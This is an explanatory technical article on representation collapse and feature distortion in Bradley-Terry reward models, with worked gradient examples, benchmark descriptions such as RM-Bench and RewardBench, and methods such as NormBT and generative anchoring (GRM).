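# Representation collapse in reward models trained on preference pairs, and whether generative anchoring prevents it

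## How a scalar reward model is trained, and what collapse means

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers use it in place of people because training a language model to answer better takes far more judgements than people can supply. They usually start with a pretrained language model, replace the layer that produces text with one that produces a single number, and train the result on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other.

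The pretrained network encodes much that preference labels don't, such as grammar, facts and the meanings of words in context. Some researchers think that reward training damages this knowledge, and that the damage helps explain why reward models misjudge answers unlike those they trained on. They propose continuing to train the network to generate text while it learns to score answers.

### From two answers to one loss

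An annotator compares two answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The first explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition", which makes it false. The annotator marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected, and together they form a preference pair.

The backbone, the pretrained transformer, takes the prompt and the chosen answer as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token it computes a hidden state, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, from that token and those before it. Only the hidden state at the last token depends on the whole answer, so the reward head usually takes that one as input. If the head is a single weight vector $w$ and the hidden state is $h$, the score is $r = w^\top h$. The same backbone and head then compute a second score from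 the prompt and the rejected answer.

The standard training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The cat example comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which reports that an existing reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer and 4.47 to the false one. The gap is 0.01, the sigmoid of the gap is 0.5025, and the loss is 0.688. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.693, so the model barely distinguishes the two answers. The same model gave 4.66 to a third answer, which was false but longer. If that were the rejected answer, the gap would be −0.18 and the loss 0.787. A gap of +3 would reduce the loss to about 0.05.

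Training changes the weights to lower this number, averaged over many pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice, in which the reward head starts from random values and the backbone from its pretrained ones, and gradient descent adjusts both together.

Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 as a model of paired comparison, and statisticians have used it to rank sports teams. The sigmoid of the gap between two scores is the predicted probability that one side wins, or here that a person prefers the chosen answer. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each item is compared far less often in reward modeling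 than in conventional rankings. A public arena compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, which is ample for estimating one strength per chatbot. In a preference dataset, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each answer, let alone for an answer that no annotator has read.

Statisticians solved the same problem for teams with few matches by predicting strength from known features of the team. In a reward model, the hidden state supplies the features. With a linear head, the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on the difference $h_c - h_r$ between two hidden states. Unlike in textbook logistic regression, the features change during training, because the backbone is trained along with the head. If the hidden state loses information that matters for an unfamiliar prompt, no reward head can recover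 it.

The pretrained network also had a language-model head, the output layer that turns a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Reward-model developers normally remove it because a reward model doesn't generate text, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use next-token probabilities, and the layer is large. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it has about 300 million weights, compared with 2,048 in the reward head. But without the language-model head, the training objective does not reward the backbone for remaining usable as a language model.

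### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection. A language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Best-of-3 selection among the three answers about the cat would return the long false one, which scored 4.66.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this setting bears the name "policy". The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

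$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\eta$ the strength of the penalty, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

Sun and colleagues stress that best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be badly calibrated and still useful. Overrating a class of answers is a more serious fault, because best-of-n selection and policy training both search for high scores and will find those answers. The result is overoptimization, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its quality, by some more trusted measure, stalls or falls. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution is a poor predictor of this problem.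 *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. Most of the argument about collapse therefore concerns out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on pairs whose prompts, responses or labelling differ from the training data.

### The claim, and three things it could mean

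*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit claim that generative anchoring prevents collapse. It describes a way to train small reward models with the help of a larger teacher model. The reward model keeps its language-model head, which is trained on the teacher's text alongside the scoring objective. Zhou, Huang and colleagues write that this generative term "prevents representation collapse by grounding the shared backbone in the teacher's generative distribution".

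The main text never defines or measures representation collapse. The introduction mentions catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network had learned before. According to the section that introduces the generative term, a model trained only to discriminate gradually loses its foundational understanding of language. These passages may describe one event or several, and they fit at least three readings of "collapse": the hidden states may use fewer dimensions than before, their features may be distorted, or the network may have lost the ability to generate text.

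A toy network shows that these can differ. Each of its hidden states has three coordinates. The reward head uses only the first, the language-model head uses only the second, and neither uses the third.

Suppose reward training sets the third coordinate to zero for every text. The hidden states then occupy two dimensions instead of three, and the information in the third coordinate is lost. Every score and next-token probability stays the same, on both familiar and unfamiliar text. This is literal collapse, but it is harmless unless someone needs the lost information.

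*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses distortion in networks where training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. Suppose the first coordinate of the features starts as correctness plus clarity, true quality is twice correctness plus twice clarity, and the reward head starts with a weight of 1. The training texts vary only in correctness, and their clarity is always zero. Training only the head would raise its weight to 2 and make every score correct. Training the head and backbone together, in small steps on a squared error, raises both the head's weight and the backbone's coefficient on correctness to about 1.41. The coefficient on clarity stays at 1 because a clarity of zero gives training no reason to change it. The final score is 2 × correctness + 1.41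 × clarity, which gives clarity too little weight.

That is perfect on the training data. But if one answer has correctness 1 and clarity 0, and another has correctness 0 and clarity 1.2, their true qualities are 2 and 2.4, while the model scores them 2 and 1.7 and ranks the worse answer higher. All three coordinates are still in use, and the language-model head still receives the same input as before.

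Lastly, suppose training flips the sign of the second coordinate in every hidden state. The old language-model head now raises the probability of tokens it used to suppress, and it produces nonsense. But the hidden states keep all their dimensions, and the scores are unchanged. No information is lost either, because flipping the sign of the head's weights for that coordinate would restore the text.

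In a real network the two heads read overlapping parts of the hidden state, so the three kinds of damage may well occur together, but measuring one does not establish whether the others are present. A reward model that writes gibberish through its old language-model head may have lost nothing that matters for scoring, and a reward model that has kept all its dimensions may still rank unfamiliar answers badly. It is clearest to use "representation collapse" for the loss of information or dimensions that the pretrained hidden states carried, and "feature distortion" for changes in the hidden states that harm performance on unfamiliar data, whether or not any dimension is lost.

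### Where the term comes from

The term "representational collapse" is older than its use for reward models. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, defined it as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". They meant that a network loses information the immediate task doesn't require. Catastrophic forgetting concerns performance on one fixed earlier task, while representational collapse concerns how useful the hidden states would be for many tasks, including ones the network has never trained on.

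To test for collapse, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then froze the network and trained a linear layer on its hidden states for each of six other language tasks. A linear layer can only use what the hidden states already make available, so its accuracy indicates what they still contain. Standard fine-tuning left worse representations than the alternatives, including their own method, which adds random noise to the input and penalises the network when its predictions change. In a second experiment, they trained the network on further tasks one after another and retested it on the first after each one. The methods ranked in the same order. Both experiments compared ways of fine-tuning, so they show that some ways preserve more than others, but they are weaker evidence of how much standard fine-tuning destroyed relative to the pretrained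 model.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also warned that the distance between old and new hidden states does not measure collapse, which applies directly to reward models. Adding the same constant to every hidden state moves all of them without losing any information. The sign flip above is another example.

Two years later, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) adopted the term and proposed keeping the hidden states near their pretrained values during fine-tuning. It used a mathematical score for the diversity of the representations alongside the earlier test with linear layers, so the term began to cover a geometric property as well as a loss of usable information.

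The idea of feature distortion comes from a different line of research than collapse. Kumar and colleagues compared training a whole image classifier with training only its last layer, using ten datasets. Training the whole network raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar data from 66% to 59%. Yang and colleagues started from this result when they proposed keeping the language-model head in a reward model, and they wrote of mitigating distortion. Zhou and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues in support of the generative term, but then refer to collapse. Because the method comes from work on distortion, evidence that it helps does not yet show that any representations had collapsed.

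Two other ideas have similar names. "Reward collapse" refers to the scores. Some ways of training on ranked answers make the distribution of rewards the same for every prompt, so a request for a poem, where answers can vary widely in quality, gets the same spread of scores as a question with one right answer. This can happen even when the hidden states have not collapsed. "Semantic Reward Collapse", which Parris (2026) proposes in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, refers to the feedback before it reaches any network. People mark an answer down because it is false, slow or badly formatted, or because it admits uncertainty, and a single number merges all these reasons. Parris offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests it. Neither idea concerns the backbone, and generative anchoring is not a remedy for either.

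### The tests

Experiments on reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. With two answers, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

RewardBench (2024) is the most widely used collection of such comparisons. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style.

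Their own RM-Bench is designed to separate substance from style. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has three correct or appropriate answers and three faulty ones, with each set written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Scoring each good answer against each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style, Easy accuracy the three in which the good answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy the three in which the bad one does. In the chat portion, a Hard comparison can set a correct answer of about 40 tokens against a formatted false one of nearly 500. A model that always scored the more elaborate answer higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, so a Hard score well below 50% suggests that the model is judging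 by style. RM-Bench remains in use, for instance in *AdaJudge* (2026).

Yang and colleagues use two smaller tests in their experiments. HHH-Alignment contains comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between model responses to a fixed set of questions. Both count as out-of-distribution there because their prompts and responses differ from those in the training set, a large pool of preference pairs called Unified-Feedback. Either could be in-distribution for a reward model trained on other data.

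*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has replaced the first RewardBench as the more demanding test for leading general-purpose reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every domain but the last, the reward model must rank one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, but the scores are not comparable because part of the drop comes from the format. A model that won each comparison 90% of the time, independently, would rank the correct answer first in only 73% of cases.

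Research on generative anchoring has not fully switched, and Zhou and colleagues still report results on the first RewardBench, along with RM-Bench. A high score on any of these tests also only partly predicts how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that performance after such training could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even when the reward model had scored well on the benchmark.

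## What the pairwise loss asks of the backbone

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the hidden states only through two scores, so a short calculation gives its direct effect on those states, which is limited to one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The calculation doesn't show what happens to the information in the other directions. Losing that information takes some further process, and researchers have described several that might cause it.

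### The push on each hidden state

Write the score from a linear head as $r = w \cdot h + b$, where the bias $b$ is a single number, and let $p = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ be the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_r} = (1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)(h_c - h_r), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = 0$$

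Gradient descent pushes the chosen hidden state along $+(1-p)w$ and the rejected one along $-(1-p)w$. It also moves the head's weights in the direction of $h_c - h_r$ and leaves the bias unchanged.

For a pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and $p$ is 0.731, so the push is $0.269w$ on the chosen hidden state and $-0.269w$ on the rejected one. If $w$ has length 1 and the step size is 0.1, the two pushes widen the gap to 1.054 and raise $p$ to 0.742. If the model had ranked the pair incorrectly, with a gap of −1, the push would have been $0.731w$ each way. At a gap of 3 it is only $0.047w$. The push never reaches zero, so the loss keeps moving the two hidden states apart even when the model already ranks the pair correctly, but more weakly as the gap grows.

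Training can't move a hidden state directly, though. It changes the backbone's weights, which all texts share. Let $J_c$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h_c$ with respect to those weights, and $J_r$ the same for $h_r$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta(1-p)(J_c - J_r)^\top w$, and the chosen hidden state then moves by approximately

$$\Delta h_c \approx \eta\,(1-p)\,J_c\,(J_c - J_r)^\top w$$

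The matrix in front of $w$ generally rotates it. So although the loss pushes along $w$, the hidden state can also move in other directions, and so can the hidden states of texts unrelated to the pair. The loss can correct these side effects only if they change a score gap in the training data.

### What the loss does not depend on

The loss depends on the hidden states only through $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, and several kinds of change to those states leave this value the same.

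Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the pairwise loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss doesn't make a 5 on a poetry prompt mean the same as a 5 on a coding prompt. The two scales are linked only because one network computes both. Adding the same vector to both of a pair's hidden states in the backbone also leaves the loss unchanged, even if the vector points along $w$.

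If a vector is orthogonal to $w$, adding it to just one of the two hidden states changes neither score. When hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, the score depends on one direction, leaving 2,047 independent directions that don't affect it. Doubling $w$ and halving every hidden state also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the hidden states' overall scale.

The directions that the head ignores can change, because training updates $w$ too. If chosen and rejected answers consistently differ along a direction orthogonal to $w$, the gradient update adds a component in that direction to $w$. The head can then use information it ignored at the start, provided the backbone still carries it.

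The pairwise loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping most of the information in the pretrained hidden states, so a network could in principle learn every preference in its training data and keep the rest of that information intact.

### A random head and distorted features

The reward head's random starting values are one possible source of damage to the backbone. Kumar and colleagues proved that a random head leads to distorted features in a simple network, and their theorem explains their results with image classifiers.

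The network in the theorem has two linear layers. A backbone matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction $v^\top B x$. The training loss is the squared error against a numerical target. The pretrained backbone $B_0$ is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an ideal one, so the features are good before fine-tuning starts. The training inputs span only some of the $d$ directions, while the test inputs include others. As an example, Kumar and colleagues suggest 100 features and 10,000 input directions, of which the training data span 5,000.

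As in the earlier example of correctness and clarity, gradient descent changes the features only for input directions that occur in the training data. To predict well in the other directions, the head would have to come close to $v_\star$, the ideal head for the original features. A random head starts far from $v_\star$, and the backbone changes while the head moves towards it. By the time the head gets close, the features in the trained directions have changed so that $v_\star$ no longer fits them. The network therefore predicts poorly in either the trained directions or the others.

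The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error outside the training distribution. The bound rises with the misalignment of the starting head $v_0$, defined as $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. With perfect pretrained features, training only the head gives no error on unfamiliar data, while training both layers from a random head gives some error throughout training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. Kumar and colleagues checked this on their ten image datasets by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the unfamiliar data. Training the whole network still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

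One remedy is to train the head first with the backbone frozen, and then train both. The head is then nearly correct when backbone training starts, so the backbone needs to change less. This method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, better than either training everything from the start or training only the head. In one dataset of animal photographs, the features of familiar images moved about a seventeenth as far as they did in ordinary fine-tuning.

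The same measurement shows that the theorem describes deep networks only loosely. Under the theorem, features in untrained directions don't move at all, but in the animal dataset, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images by 0.0167 on average, about 11% less than the 0.0188 for familiar images. The result also depends on good features and a large shift in the data. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, training the whole network did better on the unfamiliar animals than training only the head, by 71% to 66%. It also did better, by 92.3% to 82.7%, when the test images closely resembled the training images.

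Part of the argument carries over to the pairwise loss. If the backbone is linear, so that $h = Bx$, a Bradley-Terry step changes $B$ by $\eta(1-p)\,w\,(x_c - x_r)^\top$. The hidden state of any text $x$ then moves by

$$\Delta h = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big[(x_c - x_r)\cdot x\big]\,w$$

A training step on a preference pair moves a text's representation along the reward head's weight vector $w$. The size of the move depends on how much the text has in common with the difference between the two training answers. Input features that the two answers share cancel out, and features that appear in no training pair are unchanged. When $w$ is random, the first steps add preference information along an arbitrary direction, regardless of what the pretrained network used that direction for.

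The rest of the proof relies on squared error and numerical targets, and Kumar and colleagues tested only image models. But reward models commonly meet the condition of a random head, and a good modern language model plausibly meets the condition of good features. If the random head is the main cause of damage, training the head first should prevent most of it, leaving little for a generative loss to prevent. Head-first training is therefore an important comparison for any experiment on generative anchoring.

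### Neural collapse and weight decay

Neural collapse is a well-known process that does remove dimensions, and it occurs when training continues for a very long time. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers in what they called the terminal phase, the period of training after a classifier stops making errors on the training data. In this phase, the last-layer features of all examples in a class converge on a single point, the points for different classes spread out symmetrically, and the head's weights line up with those points. In a classifier of ten animals, two photographs of different dogs would end up with nearly the same features, so the last layer would retain almost nothing that distinguishes them.

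A reward model outputs a number instead of a class, so the regression version of neural collapse is more relevant. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on six datasets with between one and three numerical targets. The last-layer features collapsed to a space with as many dimensions as there were targets. Two of the datasets had a single target, a car's speed in one and a person's age in the other, and on these the features ended up near a line in the direction of the head's weights.

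Andriopoulos and colleagues also found that the other dimensions are removed by weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that networks usually train with. The features collapsed with a small amount of weight decay but not without it. To explain this, they analysed a simplified problem in which training can choose each hidden state freely. Without a penalty on size, the target fixes the part of the hidden state along the head's weights, and the rest can be anything because the loss doesn't depend on it. When there is a penalty, the rest adds to it without improving any prediction, so the best solution contains none of it.

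The same calculation works for the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose each answer appears in one pair, training can choose its hidden state freely, and there is a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2$ on each hidden state. Setting the gradients to zero gives

$$h_c = \frac{1-p}{\lambda}\,w, \qquad h_r = -\frac{1-p}{\lambda}\,w$$

For a given $w$, these equations have only one solution, in which all chosen answers share one hidden state and all rejected answers share the opposite one. Under this complete representation collapse, a fine poem and a barely adequate answer to a history question would have the same hidden state if annotators had preferred each to the alternative.

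Ordinary reward-model training is far from these conditions. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models for one pass through the data, which took 63 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 0.01, decay shrinks a weight by one part in ten million per step, or less than 0.001% over the whole run. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained one of their robotics networks for 200,000 passes through its data, about 8 million steps, and decay shrank its weights by one part in ten thousand at each step. A weight that received no other update would have shrunk almost to zero. Even one pass through 26 million preference pairs in batches of 256 would take only about 100,000 steps, and decay at Puri and Prakash's settings would shrink such a weight by about 1%.

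Many developers also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Weight decay then shrinks the correction, which pulls the network back towards its pretrained state. A rank-32 correction, the size Puri and Prakash used, can remove at most 32 of the thousands of dimensions in a single matrix's output. But it can still make some directions so large that the others hardly matter, and corrections in many layers can add up.

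Noisy labels also make the terminal phase harder to reach. Suppose annotators mislabel one pair in five, at random. The average loss is then lowest when $p$ is 0.8, at a gap of 1.39. At that gap, four pairs in five each push the better answer up by $0.2w$ and the fifth pushes it down by $0.8w$, so the pushes cancel. In a single epoch the model sees each pair once, so it cannot memorise which labels are wrong, and its training error stays near 20% at best. With repeated epochs, it could memorise them.

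None of this rules out a partial collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually. Collapse can also extend beyond the last layer. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the regression version in lower layers too.

It is also uncertain whether collapse would hurt a reward model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse often benefits classifiers. But in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data and on new tasks. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that collapse goes with higher test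 error in regression with several targets, and attributes this to features having too few degrees of freedom to reproduce the targets. A reward model has to judge prompts unlike any in its training data, so the evidence on new tasks is probably the most relevant, and it suggests that collapse would hurt.

### Compression within a single epoch

Puri and Prakash's measurements show that hidden states can change a great deal in 63 training steps. They took two reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs and fine-tuned each on 1,000 more. In some runs, the answer labelled chosen gave harmful medical or financial advice. In a control run, both answers gave sound medical advice, and the one labelled chosen was politer. They then measured the angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful answers on 799 other pairs.

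In the reward model built on Llama, the angle between the two answers' hidden states at the last token fell from 27.6° to 3.5° after training on harmful labels, and to about 4° in the control. Puri and Prakash report that the lengths of the hidden states didn't change, so the distance between the two answers fell to roughly an eighth of what it had been. Most of the compression happened by the tenth step, and it also occurred when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

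The two groups moved together here, so this isn't neural collapse, which drives groups apart while shrinking the variation within each. It's also unclear whether information was lost, because the control model still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs, although the average gap had shrunk from 37 points to 3. When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer instead of using the last one, the angle fell only from 28.8° to 22.5°, so much of the distinction survived elsewhere in the sequence.

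The model's large initial score gaps may explain the result. A reward model that separates answers by dozens of points has a very large loss on any new pair it ranks wrongly. If its gaps on the new pairs were +10 and −10 equally often, the loss would average about 5, and shrinking every gap to zero would reduce it to 0.693. Training would then compress the scores before the model learned anything about the new preference. Puri and Prakash don't test this explanation. Their loss also included a small term that keeps the scores centred, which may have contributed. A new reward model with a random head doesn't start with large score gaps, so the same compression may not occur.

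The head turned by less than half a degree. Nearly all the change was in the backbone, even though the head had already been trained. This is evidence against a randomly initialized head being the only source of large changes, though the head had been trained on the old preferences rather than the new ones.

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the reward models on the same harmful pairs. They used direct preference optimization, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the probabilities the model gives to each answer's tokens. In the Llama model, the angle between sound and harmful answers widened from 19° to more than 50°, so a pairwise loss doesn't always compress hidden states. Reading the reward from a single token may contribute to this difference, but the two kinds of model also had different starting points.

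### Easy differences

Reward models can fail on unfamiliar answers even if the backbone has lost no information. Chosen and rejected answers often differ in superficial ways, such as length or formatting, and these differences can be easier to learn than the ones annotators cared about.

Suppose that in each training pair the chosen answer is ahead by 3 units on a feature for length and by 0.5 on a feature for correctness. The head starts with zero weight on both, so $p$, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, is 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.2 gives length a weight of 0.3 and correctness a weight of 0.05. The reward gap between the two answers is now 0.925, of which length contributes 0.9. The model already predicts the labels fairly well, so the factor $1 - p$, which scales the gradient, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.28. But if a correct answer is 3 units behind a false one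 on length and 0.5 ahead on correctness, the model gives the correct answer only a 29% chance of winning.

The hidden state in this example still contains the correctness feature, and a probe could find it, but the head gives it too little weight. Poor out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore weak evidence of collapse, because a shortcut also causes it.

A shortcut might lead to real compression if training continued. The loss pushes hidden states along $w$, which now points mostly towards response length, so the length component grows. Many transformers rescale the hidden state to a roughly fixed size before the output layer, so growth in one component shrinks the rest. If the length and correctness components both start at 1 and the length component grows to 10, correctness falls from 71% of the vector's norm to 10%. The hidden state still encodes correctness, but the signal is weaker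 and harder to separate from noise.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyse a closely related problem. The size of a pair's gradient depends on how wrong the model is about the pair, as one would hope. But it also depends on the distance between the two hidden states. For the head this follows directly from the formula above:

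$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = (1-p)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

For the backbone, the gradient is $-(1-p)(J_c - J_r)^\top w$. Xie and colleagues assume that answers with similar hidden states also have similar derivatives, so that $\|J_c - J_r\| \le L_g\|h_c - h_r\|$ for some constant $L_g$. Combining the two parts gives

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \le (1-p)\,\|h_c - h_r\|\,\sqrt{1 + (L_g\|w\|)^2}$$

Under that assumption, a pair with nearly identical hidden states must have a small gradient. The inequality doesn't imply that a distant pair has a large gradient in the backbone, but in measurements by Xie and colleagues, the gradient increased with distance among pairs with about the same prediction error. The correlation between distance and the model's sensitivity to a pair was 0.93 in gemma-2b-it. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

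Suppose the model ranks two pairs wrongly by half a point each, and their hidden states are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other. The gradients on the head are 6.2 and 0.62. A third pair, ranked correctly by 2 points but with hidden states 10 units apart, has a gradient of 1.2, about twice that of the close pair the model gets wrong. A given change in the head's weights also has less effect on the close pair's score gap.

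In close pairs, a small difference often determines which response is better. In one example from RewardBench, two programs to find a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter. The correct program checks whether a divisor is prime, and the faulty one checks the original number instead. The reasoning portion of RewardBench, which contains many such pairs, had the smallest distances and gradients.

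Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/(\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon)$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce its loss by changing the distances in the weight. If the average distance is 5, the two wrongly ranked pairs above each give the head a gradient of 3.1, and the correctly ranked pair gives it 0.6.

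The reward models were trained from two language models on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs, with all weights updated for one epoch. The table gives their percent accuracy on RewardBench.

| Language model and training data | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
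| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(For the second row's Bradley-Terry average the paper prints 75.24, but its four category scores average 74.70.)

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as the analysis predicts, while the other categories changed little or had mixed results. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave gains of 5.2 points in reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 points overall (standard error 0.6). Clipping large gradients, a common way to stabilise training, raised the average score for gemma-2b-it by only 0.4 points. Removing the running average from NormBT lowered the average score to 67.78, well below the score with the ordinary loss, so the method depends on keeping the weights stable as distances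 drift during training.

The gains on harder tests were modest. Accuracy rose from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2, and from 29.5% to 32.5% on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The corrected model still scored the elaborate answer higher about two times in three, so giving close pairs more weight did little to remove the bias toward elaborate style. NormBT also selected better answers in best-of-$n$ tests with up to 402 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model, but Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy with it.

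Their optimizer was gradient descent with momentum, where larger gradients produce larger steps. Most reward model training uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Adam doesn't rebalance the pairs within a batch, so the bias should persist, but the benefit of correcting it could differ.

Two answers can also be close because they are near-duplicates, so the annotator's preference was almost arbitrary. NormBT increases the influence of such pairs, which is small under the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues used curated data and removed pairs with equal ratings, but warn that NormBT could amplify noise in less carefully curated datasets.

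NormBT adds no text-generation loss and does nothing to keep the backbone near its pretrained state, yet it improves results on subtle pairs. This suggests that some of the knowledge a reward model seems to have lost is still there, but the pairwise loss never trained the model to use it.

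## How a generative loss constrains the backbone

A developer can protect the backbone completely by freezing it and training only the reward head, but Yang and colleagues note in their conference slides that a frozen model underfits once the training set is large. They wanted to train the whole network without losing the benefit of its pretrained features, so they kept the language-model head and trained it on text alongside the reward head. They call the result a Generalizable Reward Model (GRM).

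### Two heads on one backbone

GRM's total loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The training loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a term that measures how well the language-model head predicts some text. The weight of this term, $\alpha$, is 0.01 by default.

In one training step on the pair of answers about Schrödinger's cat, the backbone processes the prompt with the chosen answer, then the prompt with the rejected one. The reward head scores each answer from its last-token hidden state, and the two scores give the Bradley-Terry loss, as usual. The language-model head turns each hidden state along the chosen answer into a probability for every possible next token. The text loss is low if the tokens that actually came next had high probabilities. At the position just before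 "superposition", for instance, the loss falls as the model gives that word a higher probability.

Each loss produces gradients for its own head, and both produce gradients for the backbone. Training therefore updates the backbone's weights using the combined gradient $(1-\alpha)\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$. If changing a weight would improve the reward scores but worsen the text predictions, the two gradients partly cancel.

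Scoring an answer requires only the backbone and the reward head. A developer can therefore discard the language-model head after training, and the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model with the same reward head. Because the language-model head isn't used in scoring, the text loss can improve the scores only by changing the backbone, which in turn affects what the reward head learns.

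GRM's default reward head is larger than the single weight vector used in the earlier calculations. It has a layer of 1,024 units, a step that sets negative values to zero, and a second layer that outputs the score. Yang and colleagues also trained a version with a linear head and found that a smaller $\alpha$ of 0.001 worked better for it.

### The choice of text and loss

GRM takes its text from the preference pairs, so it needs no additional data. The simplest of its three text losses raises the probability of the chosen answer $y_c$ to the prompt $x$, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

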